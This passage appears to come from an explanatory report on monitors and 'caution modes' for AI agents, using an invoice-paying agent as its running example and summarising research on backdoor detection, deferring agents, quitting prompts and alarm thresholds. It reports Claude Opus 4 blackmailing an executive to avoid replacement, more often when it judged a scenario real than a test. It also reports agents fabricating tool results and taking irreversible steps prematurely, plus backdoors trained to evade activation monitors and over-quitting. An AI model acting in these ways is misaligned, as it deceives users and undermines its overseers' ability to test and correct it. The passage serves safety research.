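Here z_i are the n trusted examples, ŷ is the model's own answer to x, ℓ is the loss, and w are the slightly changed weights. A low score suggests an anomaly. For example, an image classifier might recognise aeroplanes by their wings but also answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees a small checkerboard. A weight change that damages its ability to recognise wings raises the loss on real aeroplanes but has little effect on the loss on the checkerboard image.

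One reason to expect this to work for backdoors is that a stealthy backdoor has to rely on changes to the weights that barely affect normal answers, since ordinary testing would otherwise reveal it. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a tiny network of about 12,500 weights by measuring which directions of change in the weights mattered most for each kind of input. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90 percent of the effect, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images.

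On image backdoors, the researchers compared the method with seven earlier defences, using seven kinds of attack and four datasets. They rated each defence on how well it stopped attacks and how little accuracy it lost on normal images, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. When the attacker had altered 5 percent of the training data, the new method averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best. At 0.1 percent, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the score for doing nothing. The researchers also chose the cut-off that gave each run-time detector its best rating. This allows a fair comparison between such detectors, but a company that doesn't know which cases are attacks couldn't choose its cut-off this way.

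The language-model results were stronger. The researchers trained models to answer normally until a trigger appeared, and then to reply with a fixed hostile sentence. The trigger was either a simple tag in the prompt or, in a more complex version, a user biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. In a further test, they trained the model to make its activations look normal even when the trigger was present.

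| AUROC by type of backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to hide in activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result is the most interesting, because the trigger is a fact the model has to work out, and Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing. But all these backdoors produced the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter could have caught. A harder test would use anomalous outputs that look normal, like a payment to the wrong account. Keenan and colleagues did run their method on models of the Alice-and-Bob type and could separate the two characters' internal processes, but those models did arithmetic, where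 the older detectors already worked well.

The method also needs much more computation than a Mahalanobis distance, which usually takes a single run of the model. The developer must trust the process behind each reference example as well as its output. But performance fell only gradually when up to 5 percent of the reference examples contained the same trigger, so the set doesn't have to be perfect.

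### The nanobot objection

Even a detector that recognised every unusual process would flag good behaviour that is new. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended a critique of ARC's plans by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. Matolcsi illustrates the problem with an extreme version of the vault example. A robber sends in a swarm of nanobots, the AI guarding the diamond builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. The cameras correctly show that the diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted cases. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw a line between camera tampering and this defence.

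Christiano had already raised a milder form of the problem in a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). If the trusted cases contain no robbery attempts, a clever defence against a robber may look as abnormal as tampering. Matolcsi and others at ARC disagree mostly about how often this would happen. Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, even when a robber merely brings a different kind of drill, while the others expected them only in stranger situations. Matolcsi concedes that the dispute is hard to pin down without a working algorithm.

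Widening the definition of "normal" to let the nanobots through risks letting dangerous behavior through as well. A model with a hidden goal of gaining power may behave well in training because that helps it gain power, and later act against its owners because that now helps more. The model has the same reason for both behaviors if the reason is described broadly enough, so a detector using that description would not flag the change.

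ARC first proposed using more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. If nobody tries to steal it, or if the AI fights off a robber, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. A tamperer has to fool the camera and the plate separately. The detector could therefore trace the two readings back to their nearest common cause, and accept a new defence as long as that cause is still the diamond being safe.

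Matolcsi describes a later version that relies on tampering being fragile. It removes half of the actions from the AI's plan and predicts what the sensors would show. If the AI was honestly defending the vault, the diamond may be gone, but then every camera will show it missing. If the AI was tampering, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty stand.

Matolcsi thinks this is a clever idea that might sometimes be useful, but has several doubts. Nobody has worked out how to do it using the kind of explanations ARC hopes to find. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million possible subsets, although an efficient search might avoid checking them all. The AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and removing half of the hiring steps might not leave the tampering half-finished. If a robber attacks the cameras while the AI defends them, removing half of the defence will make the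 cameras disagree, so an honest AI will look guilty. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

### ARC's work in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since put most of its effort into an earlier step, explaining why a model behaves as it does. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer, writing in a personal capacity, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is mostly set aside for now. Nobody has turned the hope behind it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and Winer doesn't think anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

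ARC is currently trying to estimate what a model will do from its weights, without relying on samples of its behaviour. Suppose an invoice agent makes a disastrous payment once in a million invoices. A company that tests it on 10,000 invoices has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no disaster. ARC wants to calculate that risk from the network's structure. For simple networks with random weights, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure.

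In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who is returning as ARC's executive director, gives it about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. According to the post, ARC has done little recent work on judging outputs by their causes, because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. For now, anyone building a caution mode has to work with the cruder detectors.

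### Whether a caution mode can use such a detector

The nanobot objection is weaker against a caution mode than against ARC's original plan. ARC wanted to know whether the diamond was really safe, so it had to separate good surprises from bad ones. A caution mode can treat both alike at first. If the invoice agent finds an unusual but sensible way to verify a supplier, and the detector flags it, the agent holds the payment until a clerk has looked at it. Christiano made a similar concession in 2022, when he suggested that flagging unfamiliar situations and having people oversee them may be enough for some uses. But waiting can do harm, since an alarm that froze the guard halfway through the nanobot fight would lose the diamond.

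An AUROC of 0.762, the best result for Llama using trusted cases alone, is too low to separate anomalous cases from normal ones reliably. If normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with that AUROC catches roughly 26 percent of anomalies when the company accepts false alarms on 5 percent of normal cases. To catch 80 percent, it would have to flag about 43 percent of normal cases, and the agent would spend much of its time in the caution mode. With an AUROC of 0.982, as in the biography test, the detector would catch about 91 percent of anomalies at the same 5 percent false-alarm rate. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a company should measure these rates directly.

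If the detector performs close to chance on a task, as with Llama and city populations, no threshold will make it useful. The mode would turn on more or less at random, and clerks would soon learn to ignore it. A detector with a high average across other tasks may still do badly on the company's own. Johnston and colleagues recommend testing on benchmarks close to the intended use. For instance, a company could train a copy of its invoice model to approve payments by a faulty rule and check whether the detector picks this up. A good result would be encouraging, but a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally.

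A caution mode can also allow time for a slower and better check. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation detector with a low threshold on everything, then using their more compute-intensive method on the cases it flags. In the invoice agent, an alarm from the first detector would suspend payments, and the €18,400 would stay in the company's account while the second check ran. Fewer false alarms would then reach a clerk. The second check can't catch an anomaly that the first detector missed, and in the biography test a Mahalanobis detector would have missed a great many unless its threshold was low enough to flag nearly everything.

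## Letting the agent's own uncertainty trigger caution

The detectors described so far monitor the agent and interrupt it when a score gets too high. A company could instead build an agent that becomes cautious whenever it is unsure what to do. When such an agent finds two bank accounts for one supplier, it concludes that it can't rule out theft and asks a clerk without waiting for an alarm.

Theorists have proved that agents of this kind can be safe under strong assumptions. Experiments with working agents are less encouraging, mainly because the agents often fail to recognise when they should be unsure.

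### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that would avoid failures its designers had never listed. Their agent considers many hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions and gives each one a probability, which it updates as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the most probable hypothesis, then the next, and so on until their combined probability exceeds β, a number the designer chooses. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among the hypotheses it has kept:

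$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here M^β is the set of kept hypotheses, and V is the reward the agent would expect from plan π if hypothesis ν were true.

Suppose the invoice agent considers two hypotheses about the account ending in 4471, and values each outcome between 0 and 1.

| | The account is the supplier's | The account is a thief's |
|---|---|---|
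| Pay now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hold the payment | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The designer has set β at 0.95. If the agent gives theft a probability of 2 percent, the innocent hypothesis alone exceeds 95 percent, so the agent ignores theft and pays. The conflict in the register raises the probability of theft to 10 percent. The innocent hypothesis now covers only 90 percent, so the agent must consider both. In the worst case, paying is worth 0.1 and holding is worth 0.5, so it holds. An agent that maximised its average reward would still pay, because paying is worth 0.82 on average. β works much like an alarm threshold, even though the designer has avoided defining an anomaly. If β had been 0.85, the pessimistic agent would have paid too.

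An agent that only avoided bad outcomes would learn little, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, a person or trusted system that it can ask what to do. The agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour, each with a chance equal to its current probability. From these it calculates X, the reward it would expect if the mentor took over. It defers to the mentor if

$$X > Y + Z$$

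where Y is the worst-case value of its own best plan and Z is a random positive number. It also defers if Y is zero. Say a clerk would ring the supplier, which is worth 0.8 under either hypothesis. The clerk's advantage over holding is 0.3. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15 percent of the time and otherwise holds the payment. Because Z can be very small, the agent always has some chance of deferring when the mentor might do better, and that chance fades as the mentor's advantage does.

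Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the probability the agent first gave to the true hypothesis. The proof imagines a rival hypothesis that matches the truth exactly until E happens, after which all reward stops for ever. The number c_E is the rival's starting probability divided by that of the truth. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can count against the rival without counting equally against the truth. If β is high enough, the rival therefore stays among the kept hypotheses, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses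 another plan or defers. Nobody has to describe E in advance or even recognise it as harmful, although it must be simple enough for the agent's hypotheses to represent.

The same reasoning also blocks harmless novelties. "The company pays a thief" and "the company pays an invoice in krónur" are both unprecedented events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave both to the clerk. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999999. An agent that cautious might ask about nearly everything for years, since the theorem doesn't limit how long the questions take to become rare. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability the agent assigns to the true hypothesis before it takes over. They also acknowledge that nobody could compute the agent's decisions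 except with very simple sets of hypotheses.

### What asking for help can guarantee

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaced the enormous set of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. In its model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe on each decision has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 decisions.

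The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current case. The researchers measure its regret, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over T decisions and the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here x_t is the case, y_t the agent's action, π^m(x_t) the mentor's action and μ_t the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is 0 when the agent is as safe as its mentor, and 1 when the mentor always avoids catastrophe and the agent never does.

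Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization" so that the agent can learn from the mentor's past answers. This means that if the mentor's action was right in one case, it is nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss of safety of at most a constant times the distance between the two cases.

Even with this assumption, their first theorem shows that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero over time, its worst-case regret approaches 1. The worst case is a world with too many unrelated things to learn. For example, an agent might face 10,000 kinds of invoice, with a separate coin toss deciding whether paying or holding is right for each kind. The mentor's answer about one kind then doesn't help with any other. Each wrong choice has, on average, only a 0.0025 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. But if the agent handles a million invoices and asks about hardly any of the kinds, it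 will guess wrong about 500,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about four in a million, although the mentor would never have caused one.

The second theorem covers more orderly settings, such as a company that decides payments by a rule instead of a coin toss. It requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Such a class could include the rule "Pay if all the records agree and the supplier has been on file for a year." Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, two measures of how many arbitrary combinations of answers its policies can produce. In the VC case, the inputs must also be somewhat random.

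The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and usually follows one of them. It asks the mentor in two situations:

- At random, with a small probability. Each answer lowers the weight of the policies that disagreed with it, which limits the number of mistakes.
- When the current case is too far from every recorded case in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. This limits the cost of each mistake.

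With the right settings, both the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the number of decisions grows. The second trigger is close to the distance detector on the robot arm described earlier. It differs mainly in checking whether the case is familiar for the action the algorithm would take. A company that already has a good external detector therefore has much of what this algorithm needs.

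In the 2024 model, an agent succeeds if it avoids catastrophe, even if it does nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, added the goal of earning reward and let the agent's actions permanently change what it meets next. In their example, one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent that has tried neither can't know which is which, but a mentor can show it. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ruins its prospects early still scores badly even if it does its best afterwards. They prove that both the average shortfall per decision and the rate of asking can fall to zero without anyone resetting the agent.

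The questions become rare more slowly as n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, increases. The upper limit on the number of questions grows as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the number of decisions. Leaving out constants, the limit over a million decisions is about 3 percent of cases when n is 1, 53 percent when n is 10 and 93 percent when n is 100. A real agent might ask far less often, but even the simple image detector on the robot arm used 2,048 dimensions. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of past examples would help considerably, but they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

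The theorems' assumptions would also be hard to meet in an accounts department.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The mentor is safe, since the agent learns only to match the mentor | A busy clerk approves payments without checking them |
| The mentor follows one fixed policy from a known class | Two clerks disagree, or the company changes its rules |
| Similar cases call for similar actions | Two invoices differ only in the account number, and one of them is a forgery |
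| The agent can measure similarity perfectly | Its embedding treats 4471 and 0926 as almost the same |
| The agent sees everything relevant | A thief changed the register last week and left no conflict |

### Knowing when to hand over control

Plaut and colleagues compare needing perfect distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested how well imperfect detectors do. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot tasks. In each one, a novice agent that has mastered an easier or different version of the task faces changed conditions alongside a simulated expert. At every step, the agent must decide whether to act or let the expert take over. Each step by the expert carries a penalty, which the researchers varied from zero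 to roughly the average reward per step.

Some methods relied on the novice's own confidence. For example, if the novice gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the gap is only 0.02, so it hands control to the expert. Other methods used a separate network to flag unfamiliar inputs. The simplest called the expert at random, with a fixed probability.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and calling the expert at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence-based methods clearly outperformed the network for detecting unfamiliar inputs in 10 environments, so an agent's own uncertainty can be a better signal than the unfamiliarity of its inputs. But a policy trained with access to the test conditions and the expert, which no real agent would have beforehand, often did much better than any of these methods, so the expert's help was valuable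 but agents using the methods asked for it at the wrong times.

In 15 environments, that privileged policy did better when given the raw scene than when given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop uncertainty information that is both useful and easy to extract. This may not hold for language models, because the novices were small networks trained on games and simulated robots, while language models are trained on a great deal of text about mistakes, fraud and asking for advice.

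### Telling language models to quit

One simple approach is to give a language-model agent written permission to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this on 12 models, counting one model with and without extended reasoning as two. The 144 tasks covered settings such as banking, medical records and smart locks, and another language model simulated the tools. Every instruction was harmless but vague, and the simulator steered events towards trouble.

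Each model worked under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting. The second said the agent could quit whenever it wanted. The third told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or lacked the knowledge to act safely, but not while it still had a safe action or a safe way to find out more. A researcher who didn't know the benchmark wrote the third prompt.

In one example, a user asks the agent to move all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two. Under the first prompt, the agent sends everything to the first address. Under the second, it recognises the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. Under the third, it stops and asks which address is right.

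On scales from 0 to 3, the third prompt raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.03. The second prompt raised average safety by only 0.17. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Safety, first prompt → third | Helpfulness, first prompt → third | Tasks quit under third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
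| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The 0.03 loss in helpfulness understates the effect of quitting because it includes open models that hardly ever quit and became slightly more helpful. Among the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 while safety rose by 0.64.

The helpfulness score can also give credit for unfinished tasks. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rated how likely it was that the agent had achieved what the task called for, from 0 ("very unlikely") to 3 ("very likely"). Claude 4 Sonnet quit 104 of the 144 tasks. If those had all scored 0, it could have averaged at most 0.83, even with full marks on the other 40. It averaged 1.03, so some of the quit tasks must have received credit. This is reasonable when a good question is the best possible response to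 a vague request, but a company can't conclude from the score that as many invoices would get paid.

GPT-5 was nearly as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet while quitting a sixth as often, and it scored almost twice as high on helpfulness. A capable agent can apparently avoid many dangers without abandoning the task. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission, and stopping.

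The experiment included no routine tasks, so it doesn't show how often the third prompt would make an agent stop for no reason. An agent that quits 72 percent of dangerous tasks might also quit 5 percent or 50 percent of ordinary invoices. Liu and colleagues did measure this error, using paired tasks and 17 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both halves of a pair correctly 59.5 percent of the time, and 13 of the models scored below 50 percent. An agent that acted or held back at random, without reading the task, would have scored at most 25 percent.

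Liu and colleagues also found that skill at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to knowing when to hold back, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be better at it. An agent that relies on its own doubts needs to have them before it takes an irreversible step, but some agents recognised the problem only afterwards. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed.

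### Whether agents notice a faulty tool

Vague instructions give an agent a reason for doubt at the start, whereas the invoice agent has clear instructions but gets an odd result from one of its tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted a single fault, usually early in the run, in tasks such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. Some faults produced an explicit error message, while others made the tool return a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. A language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without knowing where the faults were. It agreed with a human coder in 86 percent of the cases that both rated.

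The agents reacted to 91.3 percent of explicit errors but only 58.8 percent of wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs with no planted fault. Some of these reports were correct, because the test environments produced real errors, such as failed logins. Still, the gap between 58.8 and 26.8 percent is narrow for a signal meant to trigger caution. The six models dated from 2025 or earlier. The agents may also have had nothing to check some of the wrong values against.

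More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered no more often overall. The agents seem to react to the error message and pay less attention to whether the content makes sense. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduced the ToolMaze benchmark, found the same weakness at the recovery stage. Recovery rates were 37 percent lower when the fault wasn't signaled, which the researchers attribute to agents trusting corrupted results too much.

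An agent can also hide a failure by making up the missing information. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value that their tools had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure. When it was, the agents reported the failure. A company could therefore reduce fabrication by making its tools mark their failures. If the supplier register marked an answer as "unconfirmed" whenever its two copies disagreed, the invoice agent would no longer have to infer the fault.

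*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a second model that compares an agent's claims with what its tools returned and prompts the agent to correct mismatches. This reduced invented answers and increased correct recoveries. However, a company that uses such a monitor is again relying on a separate detector rather than on the agent's own uncertainty.

### What developers tell agents to do

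Much of an agent's caution depends on its developers' written instructions, which often don't cover tool failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks that companies use to build agents and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

Model developers give broader guidance. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls for special care with potentially destructive actions. It says that pausing for human confirmation is usually most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. This fits the invoice well, but the principle is general, so the model must still recognise that the two account numbers are a reason to apply it.

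Vague reminders have had mixed results. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each tool result, but the two models tested with it noticed no more faults than before. Earlier research that Kraishan cites found that a short warning did help models judge single outputs from a faulty calculator, so reminders may work better on simple tasks. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), software warned the agent when a tool result broke an expected rule and listed other tools the agent could use to recover. With the warning but not the list, agents did no better than with no warning.

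A useful instruction for the invoice agent would name both the trigger and the next step, which "Be careful with payments" fails to do. "If two records show different bank accounts for a supplier, do not pay, and send both records to the accounts clerk" does so, but covers only one problem. The third prompt in the quitting experiment applies whenever the agent can't rule out harm, and still says exactly what to do then, which may be why it worked better than permission alone.

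### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that notices two account numbers may suspect that someone is testing it. The suspicion would be reasonable, because one of the four explanations for the invoice was a test by the company's security staff. The agent might then hold the payment because it expects a careful answer to score well, or pay because it believes no real money will move. Either way, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to what it will do with a real invoice.

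Anthropic found a large difference of this kind in an experiment it published in June 2025. In a fictional office, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. The model's remarks may not reflect what caused its behavior, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Blackmail is also very different from paying a doubtful invoice. But if agents' caution varied in a similar way, a company that measured its agent only in obvious tests would overestimate how safe it is.

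The models in the quitting experiment may have suspected a test, because the tools were simulated and the scenarios contained an unusual amount of trouble. Bonagiri and colleagues didn't report how often the models suspected this, so it's unclear whether Claude 4 Sonnet would also stop 72 percent of the time if real customers made the same vague requests.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it, but a company would still need to check that it does. The company could replay real past invoices with one record altered, so that the test looks like ordinary work. It could then compare how often the agent stops on these with how often it stops on naturally occurring conflicts. It could also have the payment software refuse any transfer while two records disagree, whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.

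## Setting the alarm threshold when real threats are rare

Someone has to decide how strong a signal must be before the agent becomes cautious, whether it comes from an outside detector, the model's activations or the agent's own doubts. The right threshold depends on how rare real threats are and how much is lost each time an alarm goes off.

Suppose the invoice agent handles 100,000 tasks a month, and 10 of them involve a real threat. The detector catches 90 percent of threats and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal tasks. In an average month it catches 9 threats and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

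$$p = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the base rate, t is the share of threats the detector catches, and f is the share of normal tasks that set it off. For the invoice agent, p is about 0.9 percent.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) considers a hypothetical defence against faked video and voice calls that stops 90 percent of attacks and interferes with 1 percent of honest calls. If one call in 100 is an attack, 47.6 percent of its interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3 percent when one call in 1,000 is an attack and 0.9 percent when one in 10,000 is, even though AUROC stays the same.

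Published tests tend to understate the share of alarms that would be false when threats are rare, because the tests contain so many bad runs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test cases. They then calculated how a simple detector of their own, with an AUROC of 0.879, would do at lower rates. If attackers hijacked 2 percent of sessions, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. At 0.1 percent, only 0.4 percent of its alarms would be real. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop. In its tests, 87 percent of runs failed and nearly all the alarms were correct. With a threshold that flags 10 percent of good runs, 25 percent of alarms would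 be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6 percent if one in 100 did.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what normal work looks like. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues built flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary runs but 38.7 percent of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. A company whose suppliers often change banks should therefore expect more false alarms than one whose suppliers rarely do. A stronger model does not reliably solve this. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, the monitor flagged 3.8 percent of normal runs on one benchmark and 31.3 percent on another.

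### When caution is worth its cost

A detector that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still be worth having. Let L be the loss if the threat is real and the agent carries on, a the share of that loss that caution averts, and c the cost of being cautious, such as a clerk's time and a late payment. If the agent carries on after an alarm, the average loss is pL. If it becomes cautious, the company pays c and still loses the part that caution doesn't avert, which averages p(1 − a)L. Caution is cheaper when

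$$c + p(1-a)L < pL$$

which simplifies to

$$p \times L \times a > c$$

Say a full caution mode costs €20 per alarm and averts 80 percent of the loss. With p at 0.9 percent, this mode pays for itself on payments above about €2,800. A milder mode that costs €1 and averts half the loss pays for itself above about €224. Either mode is worth using on the €18,400 invoice. The full mode is the better choice above about €7,100, because averting another 30 percent of the loss is then worth the extra €19.

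A cautious mode that disrupts little work can also be useful with a much worse detector. As estimated earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.762 might catch 26 percent of anomalies, with false alarms on 5 percent of normal cases. At the invoice agent's base rate, about one in 1,900 of the detector's alarms would be real.

| Smallest payment for which caution pays | Full mode (€20, averts 80%) | Mild mode (€1, averts 50%) |
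|---|---|---|
| Good detector (catches 90%, 1% false alarms) | €2,800 | €224 |
| Poor detector (catches 26%, 5% false alarms) | €48,100 | €3,850 |
| No detector, caution on every task | €250,000 | €20,000 |

With the poor detector, the full mode would cost more than it saved on an €18,400 invoice, but the mild mode would still save more than it cost. For payments above €20,000, the company should use the mild mode every time, even without a detector. These figures assume that threats are equally common at all payment sizes. Thieves probably prefer large payments, which would make caution more worthwhile for them and less worthwhile for small ones.

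A score just above the threshold is weaker evidence of a threat than one far above it, although the table treats all alarms alike. To set the threshold, the company needs to know how many times as common a given score is among threats as among normal tasks, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For the €18,400 invoice, the full mode is worth using once the chance of a real threat exceeds 20/(0.8 × 18,400), or 0.14 percent. The base rate is 0.01 percent, so the score must be about 14 times as common among threats as among normal tasks. For the mild mode, the required ratio is only about 1.1, so almost any evidence of a threat is enough.

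Anthropic uses this approach in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent, where a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a test on employees' real work. A slower second stage, which re-examines only flagged actions, cut this to 0.4 percent. But in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The software stops the agent and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic notes that even a 0.4 percent false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if every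 false alarm ended the session.

### How alarms add up over a long task

An agent that checks for anomalies at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the rate is 0.1 percent per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-step task is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 0.18$$

or 18 percent. To keep it to 1 percent per task, the company would need a rate of about 0.005 percent per step, or one in 20,000.

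In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same episodes, so this estimate is somewhat too high. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents that leak information, with a threshold that flagged 5 percent of calls in harmless episodes. If the alarms had been independent, about 69 percent of episodes would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59 percent, still a majority, and the paper concludes that a threshold for halting an agent has to be set per episode. The simplest way is to base the threshold on the highest score in each episode.

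Another option is to add up weak evidence as the task goes on. Cumulative-sum detection, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory quality control, keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{trouble})}{P(x_t \mid \text{normal})}\right)$$

The detector keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. Each observation x_t raises the total if it is more likely when something is wrong than when nothing is, and lowers it otherwise. The total never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset later evidence of trouble.

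Suppose the invoice agent normally finds a conflict in 2 percent of record checks, and the company guesses that a tampered register would produce conflicts in 20 percent. Each conflict adds ln(0.20/0.02), or 2.30, to the running total, and each clean check subtracts 0.20. With h at 4, one conflict isn't enough to set off the alarm. A second conflict after one clean check brings the total to 4.40 and sets it off. If four clean checks separate the two conflicts, the total reaches only 3.79 and the agent continues working.

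If the probabilities are right and the checks are independent, false alarms will be at least e^h checks apart on average. When h is 4, this guarantees an average gap of only 55 checks, though the true gap is usually much longer. Raising h to 9.2 guarantees about 10,000 checks, but the detector would then take roughly 30 checks to notice a tampered register instead of roughly a dozen. The detector suits problems that persist, such as an agent that reads delivery logs a little less often each week, but it is a poor defence against a thief who needs only one payment. The company also has to guess what trouble looks like, and a bad guess will make the detector slower.

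### Setting the threshold from clean runs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without any model of normal work or of the threat. It is a more exact version of the way the distance detector's cut-off was set earlier, from held-out normal runs. The company records the highest score in each of n such runs and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To keep false alarms to at most a share α of future clean runs, it sets the threshold at the score in position

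$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

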